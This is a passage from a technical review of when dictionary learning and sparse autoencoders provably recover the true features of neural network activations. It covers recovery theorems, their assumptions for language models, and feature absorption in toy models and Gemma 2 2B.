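Under these assumptions and some further limits on k and M, the loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary. The bound on its distance from the true dictionary is proportional to λ divided by the average strength of an active feature, with a factor that grows with the overlap between atoms. Without noise, lowering λ brings the minimum arbitrarily close to the true dictionary, but with noise λ cannot go below the noise level, so some distance remains even with unlimited data. The exception is perpendicular atoms, for which the factor is zero and the minimum is exactly at the true dictionary.

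Without noise, the number of inputs needed grows as dM³, however close the minimum has to be to the true dictionary. With noise, halving that distance takes about four times as many inputs. A limited amount of data unrelated to the model does no harm.

The assumption about signs excludes SAE codes, because when all activations are positive, their signs are perfectly correlated. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that codes are non-negative, because the opposite of a feature's direction often represents a quite different concept.

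The difference appears even with two perpendicular features that are independently active on half of the inputs each, with strength 1. If the signs are random, the pulls on the atoms cancel and the true dictionary is a local minimum. If both are always positive, every input that contains both features pulls the atoms together. The loss is then lowest when each atom tilts towards the other by about 4.6 degrees with λ = 0.1, or about 0.6 degrees with λ = 0.01. The error still shrinks in proportion to λ, so a similar theorem may hold for non-negative codes, but perpendicular atoms would no longer be recovered exactly. The tilt is smaller for rarer features. If each is active on 1% of inputs and λ is 0.1, it is below 0.1 degrees.

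The theorem's constants also prevent it from applying to dictionaries as large as those of SAEs. One of its inequalities limits the number of atoms to roughly d². For 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that inequality requires a quantity at least 8.6 times the number of active features to be below 1, so it fails even with a single active feature. Gribonval and colleagues think the d² limit is probably an artefact of using coherence in the proof. The required sample size would also be a problem, since it scales with dM³, which is about 10¹⁹ here.

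### What a local minimum leaves open

Gribonval and colleagues prove that a local minimum exists by showing that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the true dictionary than at the true dictionary itself. The loss must therefore have a minimum inside the sphere. The argument does not cover the loss outside the sphere.

The sphere's radius is at most 0.15, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in all the atoms. A random dictionary of the size above is about 500 away from the true one, even after the best reordering, so a training run that starts from random atoms starts far outside the region the theorem describes. Better proofs could enlarge the sphere, but not by much, because swapping two perpendicular atoms gives an equally good minimum at a distance of 2.

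Some wrong dictionaries also score better than the true one on the L1 criterion. Suppose two perpendicular features have activations of 1 or −1 with random signs. Half of the inputs contain both features and half contain only one. With the true dictionary, the average L1 norm is 1.5, and any small tilt raises it, so the true dictionary is a local minimum. But rotating both atoms by 45 degrees gives every input an L1 norm of 1.41. An optimiser that found the global minimum would therefore return the wrong dictionary. We could not detect the mistake by counting active atoms, since both dictionaries use 1.5 per input on average.

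Whether this happens depends on the distribution of strengths. If the activations in this example were normally distributed, the inputs with both features active would be spread equally in every direction, and the turned dictionary would lose its advantage. That may be why Gribonval and Schnass found no false minima in a two-dimensional test with 1,000 inputs, although each feature was active 70% of the time. They left open whether the same is true in higher dimensions.

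Training can also fail even when the data are adequate, as it did for three of the four kinds of SAE in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

### Making the true dictionary the global minimum

Sun and Huang (2025), in *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization*, change the objective to rule out wrong solutions that score better than the true one. They keep exact reconstruction and a form of the L1 penalty. Instead of fixing the length of each atom, they also penalize the volume of the dictionary, measured by the determinant of DDᵀ.

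They prove that every global minimum of this objective is the true dictionary, up to order and scale, if the codes are varied enough. To check this, they scale each feature's activations so that their absolute values add up to 1 over all the inputs, then form every combination of the scaled codes with weights between −1 and 1. The resulting points lie inside an M-dimensional cube and must fill enough of it. The condition rightly fails when two features have a fixed ratio, because their scaled activations are identical and all the points lie on a flat slice through the cube.

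This result is a large advance on the local theorems. It covers dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions and requires no coherence condition to learn them. Recovering the codes as well requires only that L1 minimisation works with the true dictionary. For random supports and normally distributed strengths, Sun and Huang estimate that about (M²/d) ln(M²/d) inputs are needed, or about 64 million for M = 131,072 atoms in d = 4,096 dimensions.

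That figure is optimistic for very sparse codes because it treats the share of active features as a constant. Putting 64 active features into the paper's probability bound raises the requirement to about 10¹⁴ inputs. The theorem also assumes no noise, and the random model includes negative activations. The main gap is computational, because the problem is NP-hard and Sun and Huang don't prove that their algorithm, which alternates between updating the codes and the dictionary, reaches the global minimum.

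### Algorithms that provably succeed

A few algorithms come with such a proof. Spielman, Wang and Wright published one in 2012 for square dictionaries. If A is square and invertible, each feature's activation equals a fixed weighted sum of the coordinates of x. These sums are zero on most inputs, while other weighted sums mix several features and are zero less often. An algorithm can therefore search for the features one at a time, solving a convex L1 problem for each. When there are more atoms than dimensions, such exact sums cannot exist for every feature, for the same reason that a one-pass encoder cannot be exact.

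For larger dictionaries, Arora, Ge and Moitra, and two teams led by Agarwal, used clustering. If two inputs share an active feature of strength 1, that feature adds about 1 to their dot product. Overlaps among their other features add interference of about k/√d if the atoms are random. When the interference is small, an algorithm can group the inputs that share a feature and estimate that feature's atom from the group. With k = 5 active features in d = 4,096 dimensions, the interference is about 0.08. With 64 active features, it is about 1, as large as the shared feature's contribution.

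The table uses the guarantees as Gribonval and colleagues summarise them. The numbers are for 4,096 dimensions and, except in the first row, 131,072 random atoms with a coherence of 0.10. They are only rough guides because they were calculated with all unknown constants set to 1.

| Algorithm | Limit on active features | Value | Inputs needed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman, Wang and Wright (square dictionary) | √d | 64 | d² ln² d | 10⁹ |
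| Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (clustering, then L1) | smallest of 1/√μ, d^(1/5) and M^(1/6) | 3 | M ln(dM) | 3 million |
| Agarwal and colleagues (clustering, then alternating) | smallest of 1/√μ, d^(1/9) and M^(1/8) | 2 | M² ln M | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra (clustering) | smaller of 1/(μ ln d) and M^(2/5) | 1 | about M² ln M when k = 1 | 2 × 10¹¹ |

Only the algorithm for square dictionaries allows as many active features as a typical SAE has. The others need either much sparser codes or much less overlap between atoms. The low sample size in the second row also depends on every active feature having a strength of exactly 1 or −1.

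The alternating algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues resembles the one that outperformed the SAEs in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' smaller tests. The guarantee for Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm depends on a starting point close to the true dictionary, which clustering provides. SAE training normally has no such starting point, so proofs about it need different methods, which the next section covers.

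### How well the assumptions fit language models

Most of these theorems assume that supports are random, with every set of k features equally likely, or that features are active independently. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires every set to occur. In real text, some sets never occur, and many features appear mostly alongside related ones. The harm depends on which sets are missing. If a narrow feature occurs only when a broader one is also active, every space that contains the narrow atom also contains the broad one, so the intersection argument cannot isolate the narrow atom. Ordinary correlation is less serious because, in noiseless data, a few inputs with unusual combinations can be enough to separate two features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) avoids assumptions about how the data arise, because network representations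 are so varied, and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet.

Random supports also make all features equally common. In language, some features are active on a large share of tokens and others perhaps on one in a million. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests with 100 features, the alternating method did well once each feature had appeared about 100 times. A one-in-a-million feature would need about 100 million tokens to appear that often, which is feasible. But representing a rare feature reduces the average loss very little. That fits the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, in which the SAEs recovered few features apart from the most common ones.

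An upper limit on activations seems harmless, since any finite dataset has one. The lower limit in the theorem of Gribonval and colleagues is more doubtful. Because λ must be at most a quarter of the weakest activation, no λ qualifies if a feature's activations range down to zero. Gribonval and colleagues consider this assumption unnecessarily conservative and expect that it can be dropped in future proofs.

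Nobody knows the true number of features in a language model. A dictionary with too few atoms cannot contain every true feature, and it generally cannot reconstruct the inputs exactly using k atoms for each. If a dictionary has too many atoms, the spare ones can represent common combinations of features. The theorems above, apart from the version that Peng and colleagues proved, compare only dictionaries of the correct size, so they do not cover either case.

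Exact sparsity is probably the least realistic assumption. The theorems of Hillar and Sommer and of Sun and Huang allow no error. Gribonval and colleagues allow noise, but only if it is shorter than λ, and therefore shorter than a quarter of the weakest activation. For 64 features of strength 1 with little overlap, this limits the noise to about 0.1% of the squared length of x. The TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on language models left between 10% and 50% of the variance unexplained. A better dictionary would surely explain some of that. But if even 1% of a typical activation vector's squared length comes from something other than a sparse sum of features, the noise is ten times the 0.1% limit.

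## Recovery theorems written for sparse autoencoders

Most of the classical theorems describe an ideal dictionary and ideal codes, and don't model an encoder or its training. Three recent papers analyse the SAE itself. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out which weights minimise an SAE's reconstruction error. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to related networks and look for points where training could get stuck. Chen and colleagues prove that a particular training method finds the true features. All three papers assume that x = Az, with non-negative activations.

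| | Cui and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features | Independent and equally common; no two directions overlap positively | Each active on a very small share of inputs | At most a fixed number active per input |
| Architecture | Encoder and decoder share weights; no biases | Separate weights; no biases | Shared directions, with a bias and an output scale for each latent |
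| Objective | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error | Reconstruction error, with biases adjusted separately |
| Theorem | The true directions minimise the error when at most one feature is active | Perfect and stuck solutions exist that mix up the features | Training recovers every true direction |
| Main tests | Synthetic data, Pythia-160M | Synthetic data, image embeddings | Synthetic data, Qwen2.5-1.5B |

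None of these theorems includes an L1 penalty. Cui and colleagues leave it out because TopK SAEs don't use one. Tang and colleagues list the L1 loss as a variant but analyse only the reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues use biases instead to keep codes sparse. For the standard L1 loss, the closest guarantees are the local ones in the last section, which don't account for the encoder.

### Features that cancel one another

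In the SAE that Cui and colleagues study, the code is h = ReLU(Wx) and the reconstruction is Wᵀh, so each latent's encoder direction is also its atom. Their example has three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). On one input, the activations are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The second and third features point in opposite directions and mostly cancel, so x = (0.5, 0.2).

Suppose the SAE has learned the true directions exactly. Their dot products with x are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, and ReLU turns these into the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The strongest feature looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing.

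Each latent receives its own feature's activation plus the activation of every other feature multiplied by that feature's overlap with the latent's own feature. If all the overlaps are negative or zero, the other features can reduce the result but not increase it. This reduction differs from the L1 shrinkage described earlier, which comes from a penalty that is absent here.

Adding the same amount to the second and third activations never changes x, so no method could use x to recover the 0.8 they have in common. The SAE reconstructs x perfectly with the sparsest possible code, which also has the smallest L1 norm. The classical theory also predicts the failure to recover the true activations, because three features are active in only two dimensions.

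A second example from the paper does show a weakness in the encoder. Three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the activations are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). Adding the same amount to all three activations leaves the input x unchanged, so the sparsest code that fits is (0.4, 0.2, 0), and L1 minimisation would find it. The encoder instead returns (0.3, 0, 0), which gives a squared reconstruction error equal to a quarter of the squared length of x. Part of the error in this code was unavoidable because x does not determine the activations, and the rest is an amortisation gap.

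In both examples the SAE's weights match the true directions exactly, but the codes are wrong. Cui and colleagues conclude that "full disentanglement is mathematically impossible under realistic sparsity". Their examples support that conclusion only for the codes, not the dictionary.

Their first theorem states that if the overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error however often features are active. This is true for opposite pairs, which the SAE reconstructs perfectly, but false for the triangle. If two of the triangle's features are active with strength 1, the reconstruction is half as long as the input. Making all the weight vectors slightly longer reduces the error on inputs like this one and barely changes it on inputs with a single active feature, so the original weights were not optimal. The proof shows that the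 error vector averages to zero, which does not guarantee that the gradient is zero.

### One active feature at a time

The paper's main positive result concerns features so rare that almost no input contains two of them. Each input is then a multiple of a single true direction. The matching latent returns the correct activation, and every other latent receives a negative number or zero, so ReLU keeps it off. The autoencoder recovers both the dictionary and the codes exactly.

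Cui and colleagues describe this as the limit in which the sparsity S, the probability that a given feature is absent, approaches 1. But S can be very close to 1 while many features are active. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, 64 of them active on each input, each latent is off on 99.95% of inputs on average. The relevant quantity is the average number of active features per input, which has to be well below 1. If it is 0.1, about 90% of inputs contain no features, and about 5% of the rest contain more than one. Practical SAEs use tens of latents per token, and it is hard to imagine a text in which most words express no features.

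The theorem also requires that no two directions overlap positively. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy this, so a model with 4,096 dimensions could have no more than 8,192 features. Even the pentagon in Elhage and colleagues' small network violates this requirement, because neighbouring corners have a cosine similarity of 0.31. Cui and colleagues note that TopK can tolerate positive overlaps. With k = 1, for example, the correct latent always has the largest output when one feature is active.

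They also state that the true directions are the only solution if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. Their proof covers the case of two perpendicular features, but the claim is false in general. Suppose there are four features along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and all four latents are rotated by 45 degrees from them. The input (1, 0) then activates two latents at 0.71 each, and their weighted sum is (1, 0). The rotated SAE reconstructs every other input perfectly too, although none of its latents matches a true feature.

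The same construction works in any number of dimensions. If an SAE has a latent for each of d perpendicular directions and another for each opposite direction, it can reconstruct every activation vector, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. This takes 2d latents, and about half of them are active on each input. An SAE with 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions has 16 times as many latents as this requires. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore can't make a plain ReLU SAE find the true features unless something else limits how many latents are active.

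### Weighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues propose a remedy for inputs with several active features. They compare the SAE's reconstruction error with the error in its code, which is the quantity we actually care about. If the weights are the true directions and e = z − h is the error in the code, the first squared error minus the second is

eᵀ(AᵀA − I)e

In the first example, e = (0, 0.8, 0.8). The squared error in the code is 1.28, but the reconstruction error is zero.

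The reweighted SAE multiplies the reconstruction error in each coordinate of x by a weight. Coordinates shared by many features get smaller weights, which is meant to bring the two errors closer together. This can't help in the paper's example, because the reconstruction error there is zero whatever the weights are. The formula describes the gap between the two errors only when the SAE's weights already equal the true directions. It does not show that minimising the weighted error leads to a better SAE.

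In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the reweighted SAE had smaller code errors when features were often active, and about the same reconstruction error. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions can avoid positive overlaps.

The researchers then trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, using variance as a stand-in for how few features a coordinate carries. They scored each latent by how well a language model could predict its activity from a written description. Every layer improved with reweighting, by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The average score rose from 76.1% to 79.8%, which means the latents became easier to describe but not necessarily closer to the true features.

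### Treating each feature separately

Tang and colleagues analyse a broader family of networks that share the SAE's structure, including transcoders and crosscoders. A transcoder predicts the output of one of a language model's processing blocks from that block's input. A crosscoder jointly reconstructs activations from several sources, such as different layers. In their framework, each true feature has a direction a_i in the input and a direction b_i in the target. For an SAE, the two directions are the same.

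If inputs rarely contain more than one active feature, the average loss is close to a sum with one term per feature:

Σ m_i ‖b_i − Dσ(Wa_i)‖²

Here σ is the rule that determines which latents stay on, such as ReLU or TopK. The weight m_i is the probability that feature i occurs alone, times its average squared strength. In this approximation, the SAE only has to reconstruct each feature by itself.

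The theorem bounds the approximation error by C(Mp)², where M is the number of features, p is the largest probability that any one feature is active, and C is the largest reconstruction error on any input. It applies when Mp is at most 1. At Mp = 1 the bound equals C, which is uninformative because two averages between 0 and C can't differ by more than C. At Mp = 0.1 the bound is 1% of C. The useful range is therefore about the same as in Cui and colleagues' theorem.

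If we fix which latents each feature turns on, the simplified loss is biconvex, meaning that it is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and in the encoder for a fixed decoder. Each of these separate problems is ordinary least squares. Optimising both halves together is harder. For example, (1 − ab)² is convex in a for any fixed b, and in b for any fixed a. At a = b = 0 its value is 1, and changing only one variable doesn't reduce it, even though the value at a = b = 1 is 0.

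### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

The simplified loss is zero whenever the SAE perfectly reconstructs each feature on its own. Tang and colleagues point out that an SAE with more latents than features can do this in many ways, some of which recover no true feature. They show a trained example with four features where the loss is nearly zero but no learned direction matches any of the features. The rotated SAE in two dimensions is another example.

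These wrong solutions require more active latents than active features. If each input contains one feature and only one latent may be active, perfect reconstruction requires that latent's atom to be parallel to b_i, so the decoder must contain every true direction. The encoder directions are still not fully determined, because the loss constrains only their dot products with the a_i.

Tang and colleagues also give an example of a partial minimum, a point where neither the encoder nor the decoder can improve while the other stays fixed. The example has two equally common features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. The first latent has the encoder direction (1, 1) and the atom (0.5, 0.5). The second latent's weights are all zero, so it is dead.

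Either feature activates the first latent at strength 1, and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0) or (0, 1), a squared error of 0.5 for each feature. The atom is already the best compromise between the two directions, and no other activation would reduce the error for either feature. The second latent gets no gradient, although using it for one of the features would reduce the loss to zero.

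A more general theorem covers any grouping of the features in which each one activates exactly one latent and at least two share a latent. If some encoder can produce the grouping, the simplified loss has a partial minimum with that pattern and an error above zero. (A further theorem connects such groupings to feature absorption, which the next section takes up.)

The existence of such points doesn't show how often training stops at them, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee about where gradient descent ends up. The two-latent example also depends on the limit of one active latent. With ordinary ReLU and no limit, a small joint change to the second latent's encoder direction and atom, both towards (−1, 1), would lower the loss, so the point would not be a true local minimum.

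They trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that reinitialising dead latents reduced its final loss. We would expect this if training had been stuck at a partial minimum, but giving an SAE more working latents should reduce its loss regardless of why the dead ones had died.

### A test with 1,000 known features

The Linear Representation Bench is a synthetic test that Tang and colleagues built to match their assumptions. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, and no two feature directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents.

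Tang and colleagues also tested a remedy called feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls the encoder directions and atoms of some latents towards known feature directions. They used 100 anchors in the ablation experiments. The table gives results only for features that were not anchors. A feature counts as recovered if some latent's encoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

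| Network | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average best match | Average best match with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 0.940 | 0.941 |

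The ReLU SAE did little better than chance, since 16,000 random directions would give an average best match of about 0.15. Its failure fits the argument that reconstruction alone allows too many solutions. The score may somewhat understate recovery, because it uses encoder directions, which may tilt away from the atoms in a good encoder to reduce interference.

TopK SAEs recovered most of the features even though an average of 10 were active on each input, ten times the maximum the approximation theorem allows. They recovered 86.7% of the features with k = 128, 93.9% with k = 64, and all of them with k = 32. The proofs rely on at most one feature being active per input, but an SAE can learn the right directions without this condition.

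Another experiment varied how often features were active. TopK recovered 82.2% of them in the setting labelled 0.005, 84.9% at 0.01 and 98.8% at 0.1. These labels appear to be activation rates, because the results at 0.01 are identical to those of the main test, where each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If so, recovery rose as features became more common, although the paper describes 0.1 as the sparsest setting. This may be because common features appear in more of the 100,000 inputs, which gives the SAE more chances to learn them.

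Anchoring improved recovery by 1 to 5 percentage points in the main test, but it requires knowing some of the true features in advance. With k = 64, it made recovery slightly worse (93.4%). In another set of results, the reported recovery for anchored ReLU SAEs reaches 100% of the features. The average best match in the same rows is never above 0.44, though it would have to be above 0.95 if every feature had a match above 0.95, so at least one of the two measures must be wrong.

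For real data, the researchers used CLIP embeddings of photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They treated the average embedding of each class as a true feature and anchored 30 of them. For a TopK SAE, recovery rose from 0% to 24% and the average best match from 0.52 to 0.85. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because class averages contain whatever all the photographs have in common, so a latent anchored to one class may already be close to many others. It's also far from certain that a class average is one of CLIP's features.

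### Setting how often each latent is active

Chen and colleagues study whether training reaches the true features, a question the other two papers leave open. Their data model allows more features than dimensions, as long as the number of features grows no faster than some power of d, and lets several features be active at once. Each latent has its own bias, and raising it makes the latent active more often. During training, their method adjusts these biases so that latents are active on few inputs but don't die.

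A rough calculation with 131,072 latents in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and inputs with 64 active features of strength 1, shows why this could help. The latent closest to a given feature has an overlap of about 0.068 with it, compared with a typical overlap of 0.016. Interference from all the active features has a standard deviation of 0.125.

With no bias, the closest latent is active on about half of all inputs. It is 41% more likely to be active when its best-matching feature is present, compared with 10% for a feature with a typical overlap. These effects are roughly proportional to the overlaps, so the inputs that activate the latent favour its best-matching feature only slightly, and no more than the initial overlaps did.

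With a bias of −0.375, the latent is active on only about 0.1% of inputs. Its best-matching feature makes it about five times as likely to be active, while a typical feature makes it only 1.5 times as likely. The increase from the best-matching feature is now eight times as large as the increase from a typical one, although its overlap with the latent is only four times as large. Training pulls the latent towards the inputs that activate it, so its slight initial alignment with that feature grows. If the bias were too low, the latent would never be active and could not learn.

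The convergence proof covers a simplified version of the method and has four main steps.

1. **Starting points.** With enough latents, some of them begin unusually well aligned with the true features, as in the calculation above.
2. **Encoder outputs.** The outputs approximately follow a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how a bias affects a latent's activity.
3. **Signal and noise.** Each latent's weights split into a part along a true feature and a remainder. Because activity is sparse, the sums that drive training stay close to their averages.
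4. **Growth.** A pair of equations tracks the alignment from one training step to the next, until the latent converges to its feature.

Earlier guarantees for autoencoders, such as the one by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde, assumed that training started near the true dictionary. Chen and colleagues replace that assumption with a very wide network, which is closer to how people train SAEs. Their theorem is about finding the dictionary directions, and the codes still have the amortisation gap that O'Neill and colleagues proved.

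Chen and colleagues developed a variant for language models, called Group Bias Adaptation, and tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it matched the best available trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity and found similar features in different training runs, whereas TopK achieves only the trade-off and L1 training only the consistency. They also say that, unlike TopK and L1 training, it needs no tuning.

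The theorem assumes data drawn from the paper's statistical model. Nobody knows whether Qwen's activations fit it, so the theorem does not guarantee that these features are the true ones. The results suggest that controlling how often latents are active is practical at this scale, and the agreement between runs is encouraging.

### What happens as more features become active

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study networks trained to classify inputs that depend on sparse hidden variables. They prove that under certain conditions the network's activations are a linear compression of those variables, much like x = Az. The classical conditions for unique sparse codes, and for L1 minimisation to find them, then apply to this compression. The resulting guarantee for L1 minimisation covers only finding codes when the dictionary is known.

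The experiments used three levels of sparsity, all of which met the condition for unique codes. A supervised lasso recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly at every level. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active variable and did notably worse as more became active. Because the codes were unique and could be found in all three cases, the difficulty lay in learning the dictionary.

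The decline agrees with the theorems of Cui and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues, which give their strongest guarantees when only one feature is active. But the score of 0.86 also shows how much recovery depends on the learning method. With one active variable and no noise, every activation vector lies exactly along one of the true directions, so a perfect method would score 1. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE, by contrast, learned nearly every true direction from inputs with about 20 active features. No theorem about SAEs yet explains why that training run succeeded while Zhou and Klindt's method fell short on sparser data.

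## Parent and child features: splitting and absorption

The strongest guarantees in the last section assume that features are active independently or one at a time. Many pairs of concepts fit neither assumption, because one concept includes the other. Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" feature (the child) should be active only when a "dog" feature (the parent) is active too.

SAEs handle such pairs badly in two ways. In feature splitting, a latent that covers a broad concept in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger one. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate on some inputs it should cover, because a narrower latent represents the broad latent's direction on those inputs.

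### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the dog direction is (1, 0), the labrador direction is (0, 1), and each feature has strength 1 when active. A labrador then gives x = (1, 1), and any other dog gives x = (1, 0). The true dictionary contains both directions. An absorbing dictionary keeps the dog atom but replaces the labrador atom with (0.71, 0.71), the unit vector along the sum of the two directions.

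| Coding a labrador | Honest dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Dog latent | 1 | 0 |
| Labrador latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 norm | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error if two latents may be active | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error if only one may be active | 1 | 0 |

Both dictionaries code other dogs identically, so absorption reduces the L1 norm by 0.59 on every labrador and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. It therefore lowers the average L1 norm however rare labradors are. In a JumpReLU SAE, absorption avoids the fixed penalty for one latent, and in a TopK SAE, it frees one of the k latents for another feature. Absorption stops helping a TopK SAE only if k is large enough to cover everything worth representing in the input.

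The new labrador atom is the same merged atom that led the lasso to a wrong answer in an earlier section, and the training objective now favors creating it. Once it is in the dictionary, the lasso's residual on labradors overlaps with the dog atom by only 0.71λ, below the λ needed to activate the dog latent. The dog latent is therefore active on every dog except labradors.

Ignoring shrinkage, a one-pass encoder with no bias can compute this code exactly. An encoder direction of (1, −1) makes the dog latent output 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors, and a direction of (0, 1.41) gives the labrador latent the right values.

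Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the L1 loss. They consider a range of dictionaries in which the child's atom includes a fraction δ of the parent's direction, from none at δ = 0 to all of it at δ = 1. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, and the L1 norm falls steadily as δ rises. Their child atom grows longer as δ rises, which exaggerates the decrease. With atoms of length one, the L1 norm on a labrador is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41, so gradient descent has a downhill path from the true dictionary to the absorbing one.

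We can't tell from the activations alone that the absorbing dictionary is wrong, because a model with two mutually exclusive features, "labrador" along (0.71, 0.71) and "other dog" along (1, 0), would produce the same vectors with fewer active features. Preferring a dictionary whose "dog" feature is also active on labradors therefore requires a reason other than reconstruction and sparsity.

### Absorption in toy models

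Chanin and colleagues tested this on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, using an L1 SAE with four latents. One feature, the parent, was active on 25% of inputs, and each of the others on 5%. When all four features were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features, the child, could occur only with the parent, the SAE absorbed the parent's direction into the child's latent and still recovered the other two features.

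They relaxed the setting in two further experiments. In one, the parent's strength varied slightly around 1. In the other, the strengths were fixed, but the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The table shows sample activations.

| Experiment | True parent | True child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
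| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

They call this partial absorption. In the first experiment, a single merged atom can't match every ratio of parent to child. Judging from the numbers, the child's atom appears to include enough of the parent's direction to supply a strength of about 0.78, near the low end of the parent's range. The parent latent supplies the rest. Its activation on these inputs therefore measures the excess over 0.78 and is a poor measure of how strongly the parent feature is active.

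The second experiment shows that absorption doesn't need a strict hierarchy. A short calculation explains how far it goes, using the lasso loss with the factor of ½. Tilting the child's atom by a small angle θ towards the parent saves about λθ on each input where both are active. On each input where the child is alone, it adds an error of about θ²/2. The two effects balance when

θ ≈ λ × (joint appearances / solo appearances)

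with θ in radians. In the experiment the ratio is 19. With λ = 0.01, the tilt is about 10 degrees, and with λ = 0.1, absorption is practically complete. The activations in the table imply a tilt of about 18 degrees. In similar toy runs, quadrupling the L1 penalty was enough to switch the parent latent off completely when both features were active.

### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using a parent feature with known labels, the first letter of a word. They prompted the model to name first letters and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to read the letter from the activations at the word's token. They compared each probe with the latent that matched it best in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

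No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents in the sparser SAEs had high precision but low recall, and the pattern reversed in the less sparse ones. The best compromise was an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half.

In one layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, but it is inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Latent 1085's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

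The researchers then tested whether the language model used this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S direction from the latent's atom, so the latent affected spelling through its small overlap of 0.12 with that direction.

Splitting is less of a problem than absorption. In a layer 0 SAE, one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L", so a researcher who finds both has covered the letter. With absorption, the exceptions are scattered across latents for individual words, and a researcher can't tell from latent 6510 which words it misses.

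To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for that letter. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its atom overlapped with the probe. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets of L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

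This count is probably too low, because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

The experiments show that the latents are unreliable detectors, which is a practical problem whatever the true features are, but not that "starts with S" is a true feature separate from "short". Gemma could have a single direction for "short" that includes some of the S direction, and by the argument above the activations would look the same. The case for a separate feature is that one S direction works across many words.

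### A stopping point for training

Tang and colleagues derive absorption differently. They extend their theorem on partial minima, described in the last section, to a parent concept with several sub-concepts, such as "dog" and its breeds. If some encoder can assign every breed to one dog latent, then some encoder can also give at least one breed its own latent and leave the rest sharing one. As long as at least two features still share a latent, that arrangement is also a partial minimum.

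The theorem shows that training could stop at such a pattern, but it doesn't explain why training would stop there rather than elsewhere. In the example, giving the Border Collie its own latent reduces the error, and giving every breed its own latent would reduce it further. The theory also requires independent features, but a parent that is active exactly when one of its children is active can't be independent of them. The result makes most sense if "dog" is only a name for the group of breeds and has no direction of its own. Complete splitting would then be the correct answer, and absorption would be partial splitting.

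### When the parent replaces the children

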